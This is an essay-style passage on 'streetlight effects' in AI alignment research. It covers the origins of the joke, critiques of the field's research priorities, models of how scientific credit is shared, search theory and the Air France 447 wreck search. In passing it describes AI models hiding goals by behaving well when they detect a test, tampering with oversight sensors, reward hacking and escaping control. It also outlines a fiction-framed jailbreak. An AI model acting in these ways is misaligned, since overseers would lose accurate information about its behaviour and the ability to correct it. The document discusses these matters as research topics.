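# Streetlight effects in alignment research

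## What is a streetlight effect, and what is claimed about alignment research?

A streetlight effect occurs when people search where it is easy to look instead of where the thing they want is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who hunts for his keys under a lamp because he can see there. Social scientists have used the joke since at least 1964 to criticise their own disciplines. Critics now make the same criticism of AI alignment, the field that tries to get artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. They say alignment researchers have drifted toward problems that current tools, models and metrics make easy to study, and away from the problems that carry the most risk. Some of those who disagree reply that it often makes sense to work where progress is possible.

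### The joke

In the version of the story best known among scientists, a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but "this is where the light is". *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, tells this version and adds the usual moral that when a question gets too hard, scientists are tempted by an easier one that may have little to do with it.

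The joke has been in print for about a century. In *Joke*, a 2013 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole cited the earliest printing he knew of, a column in the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. An officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is looking in Copley Square because "the light's better up here". The lines O'Toole quotes mention neither a drunk nor keys. In a 1932 Boy Scouts publication, a Mr Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill on the wrong street. O'Toole's thread also includes a version from Evan Esar's 1945 joke dictionary, in which a drunk crawls in the gutter under a lamppost looking for a lost quarter.

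A similar joke is told about Nasreddin, a comic sage in the folklore of several countries. O'Toole quotes a version from a 1989 collection in which Nasreddin loses a ring in his living room, searches there, and then moves to the yard because there is more light. In *The Lost Key of Nasruddin* (2020), a retelling after the writer Idries Shah, he drops a key in the basement, and his wife helps him search outdoors before asking where he dropped it. Tradition places Nasreddin in the thirteenth century, but storytellers kept changing the stories about him, so his appearance in this one is poor evidence that it is older than the *Herald*'s version.

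The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to research in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences. He told of a drunkard who looks for his house key under a lamp, away from where he dropped it, and called the fault "the principle of the drunkard's search". He thought it spoiled much of the work in behavioural science, and much of what philosophers wrote about the logic of that science. Looking back in 1980, he listed it beside the law of the instrument, his name for the failing of a boy who gets a hammer and concludes that everything he meets needs hammering. The first failing comes from looking where it is easy to see and the second from relying on the tool at hand, but in a laboratory the two tend to merge, since a good tool makes the problems it fits easier to see.

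Some people use the joke without meaning it as a criticism. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, used it to describe how science works, and added that science "has no other choice".

### Three judgements

Kaplan and Chomsky can use the same story for opposite purposes because it contains three separate facts: where the object probably is, where looking is easy, and where people actually look. An accusation of streetlighting (the term on alignment forums for searching under the lamp) is sound only if the accuser is right about all three.

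In the joke, the man knows that he lost his keys in the park, so searching under the streetlight is pointless. In one retelling, he says only that he *more likely* dropped his wallet across the street. This makes him much less foolish, because the wallet may be under the light and looking there is easy. Searching there for a few minutes before crossing the road could be quite sensible. Search theory, a branch of applied mathematics, has an exact rule for weighing likelihood against ease.

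Research almost always resembles the altered joke. Alignment researchers are looking for a technique or an insight that would prevent a grave failure of AI, but nobody can say with confidence where it lies, as the man who remembers the park could. A method for explaining small neural networks might grow into one for explaining large ones, or it might fail on the first serious model. There are some good arguments about which will happen, but none settles the question.

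A research problem can be "easy" in two senses. It may be tractable, meaning that effort on it brings real progress, or it may only let a researcher get a clean number by the conference deadline. Tractability is a reason to work on a problem, but a convenient number is a reason only if it tracks something that matters. Better tools and more capable models have also made it possible to test by experiment some questions that could only be argued about a few years earlier, so judgements about which problems are hard to study go out of date.

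Where researchers look is the only part of a streetlight claim that an outsider can count. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and confirmed 2,182 of them as AI safety research. Only 28 of those were mainly about scheming and deception by models, keeping an untrusted system under control, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This count measures only how researchers distributed their effort, and only for work that became conference papers. Whether 28 is too few depends on how likely such work is to help, which we can't learn by counting papers.

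A streetlight effect here means that easily studied problems get more effort than their chance of producing useful results justifies. Uneven effort alone is not a streetlight effect, because if the easy problems are also the promising ones, most people should be working on them.

### One researcher and the whole field

The joke has one searcher, but a research field has thousands, and choices that are reasonable individually can add up to a poor result. Suppose a hundred researchers each choose between an easy problem, on which a year's work will probably produce something useful, and a hard one, on which it probably won't. Each may reasonably choose the easy problem, but if all hundred do, the last fifty may mostly repeat the work of the first fifty, and nobody will have found out how hard the hard problem is. Conversely, someone may pick a problem out of timidity and happen to fill a gap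 in the field.

Development economics had a similar dispute. GiveWell's *In defense of the streetlight effect* quotes, and then answers, a passage in which the economist Martin Ravallion objected to the fashion for evaluating aid projects by randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives a programme. He thought nobody was likely to randomise roads or dams on any reasonable scale, so the projects that suit a trial are "a non-random subset" of what donors do. Each trial may be an excellent use of the researcher's time, but the worry is that together they leave the roads and dams unexamined.

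Accusations of streetlighting in alignment often mix these two levels. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) applies the term to the large majority of people working on AI safety, and did more than any other post to establish it in the debate. A later reviewer answered that much of what the post condemns is researchers correctly prioritising tractable work. One can accept that defence for each researcher and still think that the field as a whole has too many people working on the wrong problems. One can also think a particular project is worthless without having a view on the field.

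### What alignment researchers work on

Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which Silva and Oduro define as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Their definition is a fair guide to current usage. Alignment is the part concerned with what a system is trying to do. Researchers commonly divide it into outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective captures what developers want, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective or some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour during training.

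*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems. Two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, come up constantly in arguments about streetlight effects. Reward hacking is when a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. The other three are harmful side effects, safe exploration (learning by trial without doing damage) and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

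Alignment researchers are most deeply divided over how to proceed. Prosaic alignment tries to make AI systems built with today's machine-learning methods safe, mostly through experiments in which researchers change a current model's training or safeguards and measure what happens. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals and agency are, and it seeks results that hold for any advanced AI, however it is built. For years the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was closely associated with this approach. A commenter on Wentworth's post, who had once received MIRI's support, calls the broad goals of agent foundations "load-bearing" for any serious approach to alignment, and says that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. This resembles the Nasreddin story, in which he searches the dark room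 before going out to the yard.

Several kinds of prosaic work come up repeatedly in the dispute. One is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A network is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so researchers have to infer them from the numbers. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable task.

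A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training should have made it refuse. For example, a model that refuses a direct request for instructions for making a weapon might provide them when asked to write a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the procedure. Red-teaming is the practice of looking for such inputs so that developers can block them.

Evaluations are tests of AI systems. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software, and others measure tendency, such as whether it lies when a lie would help it finish a task. Every test can be judged on its construct validity, which is how well it measures what its designers say it measures. A written driving test is a good test of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but a weaker test of whether they will obey them on an empty street at night.

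Biologists study model organisms such as fruit flies and mice because they can run experiments on them that they cannot run on people. Alignment researchers have borrowed the term for an AI model that they deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study the flaw and test whether their methods would detect or remove it.

### The claim

Critics who see a streetlight effect in alignment research claim that the field puts too much effort into small models, chatbot attacks and easy tests, and too little into deception, loss of control and systems more capable than people. They say researchers choose the favoured problems because those problems are easy to study, not because solving them would remove more risk or because the work is more likely to succeed. This cause distinguishes a streetlight effect from other misplaced effort, which can come from fashion, funders' tastes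 or honest mistakes about where the danger is.

Critics who say alignment researchers study small models too much are mainly criticizing interpretability. A researcher can hope to trace each step by which a small network does a simple task, but critics doubt that such explanations carry over to the large models whose failures would matter. Critics also say jailbreaks get too much attention. Jailbreaks are attractive to study because success is easy to score, since the chatbot either produced the forbidden text or did not. Critics worry that the worst failures may instead come from a system that acts on its own goals, without any malicious user.

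The philosopher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum makes the complaint about easy tests most precisely in a talk called *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. According to its abstract, the standard method is to describe a situation to a language model in a questionnaire and ask what it values or would do. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, which makes it much more dangerous. Agents receive different inputs, can take different actions, and act in an environment that responds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum infers that a model's answers about hypothetical cases are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave in real ones. The method also makes the strong assumption that models can and will accurately report what they would do. He concludes that the tests lack construct validity for real-world risk, and he thinks current alignment training methods have a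 structurally similar flaw. His inference about agents is plausible, but it rests on how different the two situations are. An experimenter could test it by comparing the same model's questionnaire answers with its behavior as an agent.

The neglected problems are each hard to study for a different reason. Deception here means that a model hides its actions or goals, perhaps by behaving well whenever it detects a test, so researchers cannot rely on the usual method of watching what it does. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, and nobody can safely stage the full event to study it. Researchers do not yet have a system more capable than people across the board to experiment on, and they disagree about how much they can learn about one from today's models.

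Some critics think the field is neglecting entirely different problems. Silva and Oduro hold that it overlooks harm that AI is already doing, above all to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers they examined, eight mention race and none names a Black community. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the neglect of addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop exercising. Wentworth wants researchers to face the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence, while Silva and Oduro want them to gather evidence from people and from systems already in use. The same tally of conference papers gives some support to both complaints, since it includes 28 papers on control, deception and similar topics and eight that mention race, but these critics would send researchers in opposite directions.

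## What pulls researchers toward the easier problems?

People who think alignment research has a streetlight effect explain it in different ways. Wentworth attributes it to which newcomers stay in the field and to a habit of avoiding problems with no obvious place to start. Other writers point to how scientists share credit, the interests of AI companies, and limits on who may study the most capable models.

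### Who stays in the field

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth gives most weight to selection. He imagines two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, each with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical AI governance. Bob has a few small results and carries on. If Alice had persisted, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of results.

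This can happen without anyone being mistaken or dishonest. Alice judges her prospects accurately, Bob produces real results, and the funders reward what they can measure. Wentworth thinks Bob's results bring nobody closer to solving a problem on which human survival might depend, but the model does not assume this.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a hundred newcomers divide evenly between an easy problem and a hard one, and anyone who goes a year without a result leaves. If the yearly chance of a result is 80 per cent on the easy problem and 20 per cent on the hard one, then after two years about 32 people are still working on the easy problem and two on the hard one. The share working on the easy problem has risen from half to 94 per cent without anyone changing their mind about which problem matters more.

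That calculation doesn't include the importance of either problem, so the field would become just as lopsided if the easy problem were the more important one. Wentworth accepts this, and writes that under his model the easy things may be the right ones to focus on. But if the model is right, we can't conclude that a problem matters just because many capable people work on it.

He also thinks few people get anywhere on the hard problems because of who the field recruits. Many newcomers, he says, come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks finding a foothold takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. One later reviewer replied that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background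 of people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. If he is right about the skill required, recruiting different people would raise the 20 per cent in the example and weaken the selection effect.

### How scientists share credit

Researchers can also crowd onto an easy problem without anyone leaving the field. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren's 2011 paper *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* models how researchers spread themselves across questions when they hope for credit.

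Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) set out the basic model in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a report for a university course. Each researcher chooses one project. A project has an importance *w*, its value to society if it succeeds, and each person working on it has a chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. If *k* equally able people work on it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so its expected value to society is *w* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]. Those who succeed divide credit of *w* equally, so each of the *k* people can expect credit equal to one *k*th of the project's expected value.

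Suppose two researchers face an easy problem worth 10, which each has a 90 per cent chance of solving, and a hard problem worth 20, which each has a 20 per cent chance of solving.

| Where the two researchers work | Expected credit for each | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the easy problem | 4.95 | 9.9 |
| One on each problem | 9 (easy), 4 (hard) | 13 |
| Both on the hard problem | 3.6 | 7.2 |

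Society does best when the two researchers work on different problems. But whoever takes the hard problem expects only 4 in credit and could expect 4.95 by joining her colleague on the easy one, so both work on the easy problem. A second person there raises the chance of a solution only from 90 to 99 per cent, which is worth 0.9. The researcher who joins expects more than five times that in credit because the rule also rewards her for a result her colleague would probably have reached alone.

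A community can restore the split by rewarding the hard problem above its real importance. If solving it earned 25 in credit instead of 20, the person working on it alone would expect 5 and would stay, and her colleague would keep the easy problem, expecting 9. The extra reward has to be moderate, because if the credit rose above 50, both would work on the hard problem, and the expected value to society would drop to 7.2, less than when both worked on the easy one.

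Kleinberg and Oren had this kind of repair in mind. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), their main finding was that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to ensure that somebody works on them. They also showed that equal sharing always gives society at least half the value of the best arrangement, and that finding the best arrangement is computationally hard in general. A funder would face that difficulty even if it knew the right values of *w* and *p* for every project. In alignment, people disagree about both, and a researcher's credit depends on what reviewers and funders believe about importance.

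Small changes to the rules can make crowding much worse. Carmon and his colleagues thought equal sharing unrealistic, since two groups that publish nearly the same result at about the same time often both get cited. If everyone who succeeds gets full credit, each person picks the project with the highest *w* × *p*. In their example, there are as many projects as researchers, all are certain to succeed, and one is worth slightly more than the rest, so everyone chooses that one and nobody does the others. They found that the outcome can also be catastrophically bad when researchers refuse any project whose chance of success falls below some threshold. This caution would push people away from hard problems in particular.

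Fear of losing a race works the other way, because it gives researchers a reason to spread out across problems. In a model by Carmon and colleagues, equally able researchers can settle into an arrangement worth as little as half as much as the best one. When the model includes a penalty for seeing someone else solve one's problem, the arrangement they settle into is worth at least two-thirds as much as the best one.

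Publishing partial results may also reduce the number of people working on a hard problem. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled scientists deciding whether to leave their ordinary work and join a race to solve something big. In their model, sharing partial results sometimes slows science down, though it is meant to speed it up. Some researchers leave after finishing the easy stages, but would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had earned credit. Alignment researchers often publish partial results, on forums as well as at conferences, so the same may happen in their field.

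### Flinching

Wentworth does not think incentives explain everything. In his other model, Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the extreme case, nobody could tell that anything was wrong, so nobody could develop a fix by trial and error. Carol wonders whether one could manage without trusting the sensors at all. After a few seconds of seeing nowhere to begin, she turns back to something easier, and Wentworth says she is streetlighting from that moment.

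Carol justifies her choice of an easier problem afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help make near-term AI safe and that those systems can then solve the harder problem. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider how to justify her choice, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

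Alice spent months finding out that she had no way into her problem, while Carol made the mistake of giving up before she could know. This makes the flinching model a more serious charge than the selection model, and a harder one to check. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation, so a good reason for a researcher's choice looks the same as a bad one. Some of the reasons on his list may also be true, since solving an easier version does sometimes lead to the harder one. His evidence is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt and "apparently" made simplifying assumptions very reliably. This shows that the temptation is common, but the players had only an afternoon, and a researcher has years to come back to the part she skipped.

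One commenter on the post asked whether flinching happens at all, since people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. The commenter thought about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem, and doubted that Wentworth could talk them out of their research plans. They conceded that researchers they did not know were probably doing worse.

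Other commenters answered from experience. One said that people absolutely do flinch from the hard problems, and that five years earlier they had been more open about it. They would say that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI safety. Another had met 100 to 200 people working on AI safety in about two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable or comfortable things, but expected a similar pattern even in an ideal world.

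These reports support Carol's story less than they seem to. Someone who says that a problem is too hard and that he needs an income has made a deliberate choice, which is closer to Alice's case than to a reflex. The person who met 100 or more researchers was describing what they worked on, which the selection model predicts too. The sceptic's figure also has a weakness, because people tend to know colleagues who share their judgement about what is worth doing.

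### What companies and regulators want

Wentworth also applies selection to ideas inside companies. He imagines the head of an AI laboratory who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy, perhaps as political cover or out of real but self-serving concern. The executive consults two prominent safety thinkers, one who believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and another whose view, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. The executive adopts the more permissive view as company policy, and the version that spreads through the laboratory permits racing more readily than the thinker intended. A reviewer who rejected most of Wentworth's post agreed that people at AI laboratories have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

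*What just happened?*, a forum post on the recent history of AI safety, describes how this can work in one person's mind. The future could go so many ways that almost anyone can find a scenario in which their own research matters. Outside incentives then lead people to concentrate on the scenarios that suit them, a problem the post describes as especially severe inside companies trying to build human-level AI. Such a researcher only has to give a convenient scenario more weight than it deserves, without ever meeting a hard problem and retreating from it as Carol did. An outsider would struggle to prove the bias.

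Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen take up the incentives of the industry as a whole in *Brainrot*. They were trying to explain why companies and academics pay so little attention to deskilling and addiction, and proposed five causes:

- Regulation. Companies that break the law risk fines, suspension or exclusion from a market, so they give priority to harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
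- Corporate incentives. Firms want products that people trust and feel comfortable using, which gives them a commercial reason to reduce false statements and offensive replies.
- Tangibility. A violent image or a hateful sentence is there to be seen. The gradual loss of a skill is much harder to identify, especially early on.
- Low-hanging fruit. Red-teaming and labelled examples bring quick progress on some harms. Academics need publications, and companies can use early progress to build trust in a product.
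- Industry's hold on academic research. Companies have the money and the computers, and hire away much of the talent, so academics tend to study or refine what companies have already built.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their list is not exhaustive and relies heavily on their own perception, so it is best read as a set of hypotheses. Their own results count against the hypothesis that researchers favor tangible problems. They class false and misleading information as less tangible than violent content, because people dispute what is true and checking takes work, yet the topic is among the most studied in their survey of the literature. Commercial interest explains this better, since users who catch a chatbot making things up stop trusting it.

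The five causes also don't explain the neglect of deception and loss of control equally well. A company has an obvious interest in not losing control of its own systems, so corporate incentives could push in either direction. Tangibility and quick results explain the neglect better, because a model that hides its aims may never produce an incriminating sentence for anyone to count. These two causes can also reinforce each other. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's example, toxic language attracted attention early and people built datasets and tests for detecting it, which would have made later projects on it easier.

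### Who has access

Companies influence academic research partly through the access they give to their models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect, alter or retrain the model. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights private. Outsiders can usually send these models text and read the replies, but cannot look inside them.

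Unequal access to models would by itself produce part of the pattern that critics complain about. Someone who can only exchange text with a model can look for jailbreaks but cannot trace circuits. Tracing circuits requires an open-weight model, and on a university budget probably a small one. Only a company's staff, and any outsiders it lets in, can do both kinds of work on its best model. Academics may know exactly where the danger is but lack the access they need to study it.

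Bergstrom and colleagues' model of scientific races includes a barrier of this kind, an entry cost *F* for learning the techniques and equipping a laboratory. A researcher's expected payoff is (*h*/*H*) × (*V* − *xd*) − *F*, where *h* is her own resources, *H* is the total resources of everyone in the race, *V* is the reward for solving the problem, *d* is its difficulty, and *x* is the cost of neglecting her other work. In their example, three researchers have resources of 10, 5 and 4, with *V* = 20, *d* = 5, *x* = 1 and *F* = 4. The most likely outcome is that the two strongest enter, with expected payoffs of 6 and 1. If the entry cost rises to 6, the second researcher would expect to lose 1, so she stays out. A closed AI model raises the entry cost for everyone outside the company that owns it, so a problem can lose most of its potential researchers even if they all still think it is important.

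Chalkidis and Søgaard also note that academics may be unable to work on some malicious uses of AI because they lack suitable datasets and tests, but they do not measure how much research this prevents. People inside AI companies have access to frontier models, so lack of access cannot explain why they would choose easy problems. Wentworth's criticism covers many of these people too.

### Problems that outsiders can see

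If these explanations are right, too much work on easy problems wastes effort. Wei Dai, a veteran writer on AI safety, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some of this work could do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without noticing them.

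Solving a visible problem faster can be dangerous because it leaves less time to solve hidden ones. Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved the one safety problem its board understands, and a problem the board has never heard of needs six more years of work. If the visible problem also takes six years, researchers will have solved both by the release. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in three years, the company releases the system with the hidden problem half solved. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He compares it to research that makes AI more capable, because both bring deployment closer.

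Dai adds that illegible problems stay neglected partly because a problem that leaders cannot see is probably hard for researchers and funders to see too. Someone working on it then has the same trouble as Alice in showing that the work is worth funding. Dai therefore thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists examples he has worked on, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people are to rely on them for safety research.

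Dai's argument assumes that leaders will hold back deployment while they can see unsolved problems. One commenter called this the halt assumption and pointed out that unsolved alignment problems were already visible, yet nobody powerful seemed to be stopping. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy anyway, solving a legible problem makes the deployed system safer without bringing deployment forward. One contract cannot settle whether they will, and the answer may depend on the problem. Leaders might delay a release over a security flaw but not over an embarrassing chatbot, in which case Dai's argument would hold only for the problems they take seriously.

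In a footnote, Dai also restates an objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a legible problem may be a step toward an illegible one. For example, training today's models on people's ratings of their answers might teach researchers things they will need for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Dai replies by asking how promising that route is, and whether some still less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader did not much share Dai's worry about lost time, but was more concerned that the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example.

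The commenter who questioned the halt assumption also suggested that legibility might track importance fairly well. In that case, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to obscure ones that people had ignored for good reason. Dai also argues that work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it, if other problems remain hidden, so he wants researchers to be ready to change direction when that happens. One reader answered that problems usually become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is often a good way to get other people to see it.

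## When is it rational to search where the light is?

A researcher who picks an easy problem for a bad reason may still have picked the right one. To find out, we have to compare the chance of finding something under the lamp with the chance of finding it elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces the mathematics of that comparison to a US Navy group seeking better ways to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. Bernard Koopman wrote up the early results in 1946, and the US Coast Guard still uses methods descended from them to plan searches for people lost at sea.

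### The rule

The joke's "light" combines quantities that search theory treats separately. The prior probability *p* is the chance that the object is in a given place before anyone looks (a different *p* from the one in the credit model above). The detection probability *q* is the chance that one look finds the object if it is there, and *c* is the amount of resources a look takes, usually time. One look succeeds with probability *p* × *q*, and the best place to look next is wherever *p* × *q* / *c* is largest. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the rule to Blackwell, whose solution Matula reported in 1964, and to Black, who found it independently in 1965.

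Each failed look makes the next one in the same place less valuable. If the object is there, the chance that *k* looks all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so after *k* failures the next look is worth *p* × (1 − *q*)ᵏ × *q* / *c*.

A searcher should take the most valuable look first. Suppose he plans a look with a 4 per cent chance of being the one that finds the object, followed by a look somewhere else with a 10 per cent chance, and both take the same time. If he swaps them, he finds the object one look sooner in ten cases out of a hundred and one look later in four. The other cases are unaffected, so the swap saves time on average, and he can repeat such swaps until the looks run from most to least valuable. This order never puts the third look in a place before the second, because each look in the same place is less valuable than the one before.

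Koopman assumed that a searcher can divide effort, such as miles of a ship's track, as finely as he likes. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes Koopman's simplest case, which has two regions. The searcher puts all his effort into the more promising region until he reaches a threshold, then divides any further effort between the two. Koopman also found that replanning after a failed search leads to the same total allocation as planning everything at the start. A good plan already allows for failure, so an early failure is no reason to depart from it.

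### Two looks under the lamp

Suppose the man in the joke thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his key is under the lamp and an 80 per cent chance that it is in the dark. One look under the lamp has a 50 per cent chance of finding the key if it is there, while one look in the dark has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. Every look takes the same effort.

| Look | Value under the lamp | Value in the dark |
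|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1000 | 0.0400 |
| 2nd | 0.0500 | 0.0380 |
| 3rd | 0.0250 | 0.0361 |
| 10th | 0.0002 | 0.0252 |
| 11th | 0.0001 | 0.0239 |

The searcher should look twice under the lamp, then ten times in the dark, and then under the lamp again. He is right to start in the light, even though the key is four times as likely to be in the dark, but staying there would be a mistake. Two failed looks cut the chance that the key is under the lamp from 20 per cent to about 6, and if he only ever looks there, his total chance of finding it can never exceed 20 per cent. Twelve looks in the best order give him a chance of about 47 per cent.

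The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, notes that people who have lost something usually look first in the most likely place, and that the mathematics supports this. That holds when every place is equally easy to search. When the area under the lamp is ten times easier to search, as here, it makes sense to look there first if the chance that the key is there is above one in eleven. If that chance is 5 per cent, the searcher should look in the dark thirteen times before trying the lamp.

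### Building a lamp

The man could also pause his search to put up a second lamp in the dark area. Suppose this takes as long as six looks and raises *q* there from 0.05 to 0.5. If he has time for twelve looks in all, he has six left after building. He should spend four of them under the new lamp and two under the old one, which gives him a 90 per cent chance of success. Without the new lamp, he would need 47 looks to have the same chance.

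| Time available, in looks | Chance of success without the new lamp | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The new lamp is worthwhile only if he has time for at least seven looks, so a deadline can reverse the choice. Two alignment researchers might agree about where the answer probably is and how hard it is to see, but disagree about whether to build better tools because one expects dangerous systems in three years and the other in fifteen.

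Someone who followed the rule one look at a time would never build the lamp, because building takes as long as six looks and has no chance of finding the key. The rule works because each look in a place has a smaller chance of finding the key than the one before. Building breaks this pattern, since a long stretch with no chance comes before a look with a 0.4 chance, so the man has to compare whole plans. If he has no deadline and wants his key back soon, he should take one look under the old lamp before building. Building and then taking three looks gives him a 70 per cent chance in the time of nine looks, or about 0.078 per look. That is less than the chance from his first look under the old lamp and more than the chance from his second.

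He may not be sure that the new lamp will work. If he has time for twelve looks and can tell at once whether it works, building it is still the better choice when the chance of success is above about 29 per cent. That is encouraging for researchers who build tools, but the result depends on how much the tool would improve the search. The lamp multiplies *q* by ten, and few research tools can be counted on to do that.

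Another kind of investment improves the searcher's idea of where to look. The Coast Guard's guide describes how oil companies set off small explosions and record the echoes before they pay for drilling. This changes *p* without improving the drill. Alignment researchers make both kinds of investment. A study of whether current models ever hide their goals informs *p*, while an artificial test case with a known hidden goal is meant to raise *q*.

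*Look Under the Light Post*, a forum essay about alignment, adds the constraint that people can build new lamps only where there is already enough light to work. If so, some work under the old lamp has a value that the table leaves out, because it extends the area where the next lamp can go. Someone who studies small networks in the hope of learning to read large ones is betting on this. The bet fails if the lit area never grows toward the key.

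### Air France 447

Unlike the man in the example, real searchers often don't know how good they are at spotting what they are looking for. The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how an inflated *q* can harm a search. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Investigators worked out that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. The flight data and cockpit voice recorders carried beacons that were supposed to send out a sound signal on contact with water, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing.

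In August 2009 the investigators searched part of the seabed with sonar. They chose the area because it suited the sonar and nobody had searched it yet, according to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014). In 2010 they searched a rectangle that oceanographers had recommended after tracing the drift of bodies and debris backwards, and then extended the search to the south and west. Neither the 2009 nor the 2010 search found the wreckage.

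The French investigators then asked Stone's team to map the probabilities of where the aircraft might be. The team combined three accounts of where it might have come down, then lowered the probability of each place according to how well earlier searches had covered it. For the beacon search, they estimated that the ships' equipment had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working beacon within range, and that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92 per cent. If they survived or failed together, it was 72 per cent. The team settled on 77 per cent, so they reduced the weight of every place the ships had covered to 23 per cent of its earlier value.

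The true figure was close to zero. The ships had passed over the wreck without detecting a signal. When investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a charged battery, it produced no signal, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed.

The 77 per cent estimate was far too high, but because it was below 100, the area stayed on the map. The team also doubted the beacons, so it drew a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lies in a high-probability part of that map. In 2011 the searchers began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) notes that they would not have found it if they had assumed that the ships had already ruled that area out.

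Stone and colleagues, who have an interest in the method, say that failing to use their kind of analysis to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh thought differences in information and belief might matter more than technique. Stone (2014) accepted in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that the team should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of each wreck location jointly. Hearing no signal was evidence about whether the beacons were working as well as about where the wreck was, and a joint calculation would have quantified that evidence.

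A failed research programme raises the same question of whether there was nothing to find or the method could not have found it. This question matters for agent foundations, which many people reportedly wrote off after MIRI's retreat. In the example, ten failed searches in the dark with *q* at 0.05 lower the probability that the key is there from 80 per cent to about 71 per cent. A searcher who wrongly believes that *q* is 0.5 will lower it to less than half of one per cent and never go back. How strongly MIRI's failure counts against agent foundations therefore depends on how likely its methods were to succeed if there was something to find, which people who write off the approach rarely estimate.

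### Where research differs from looking for a key

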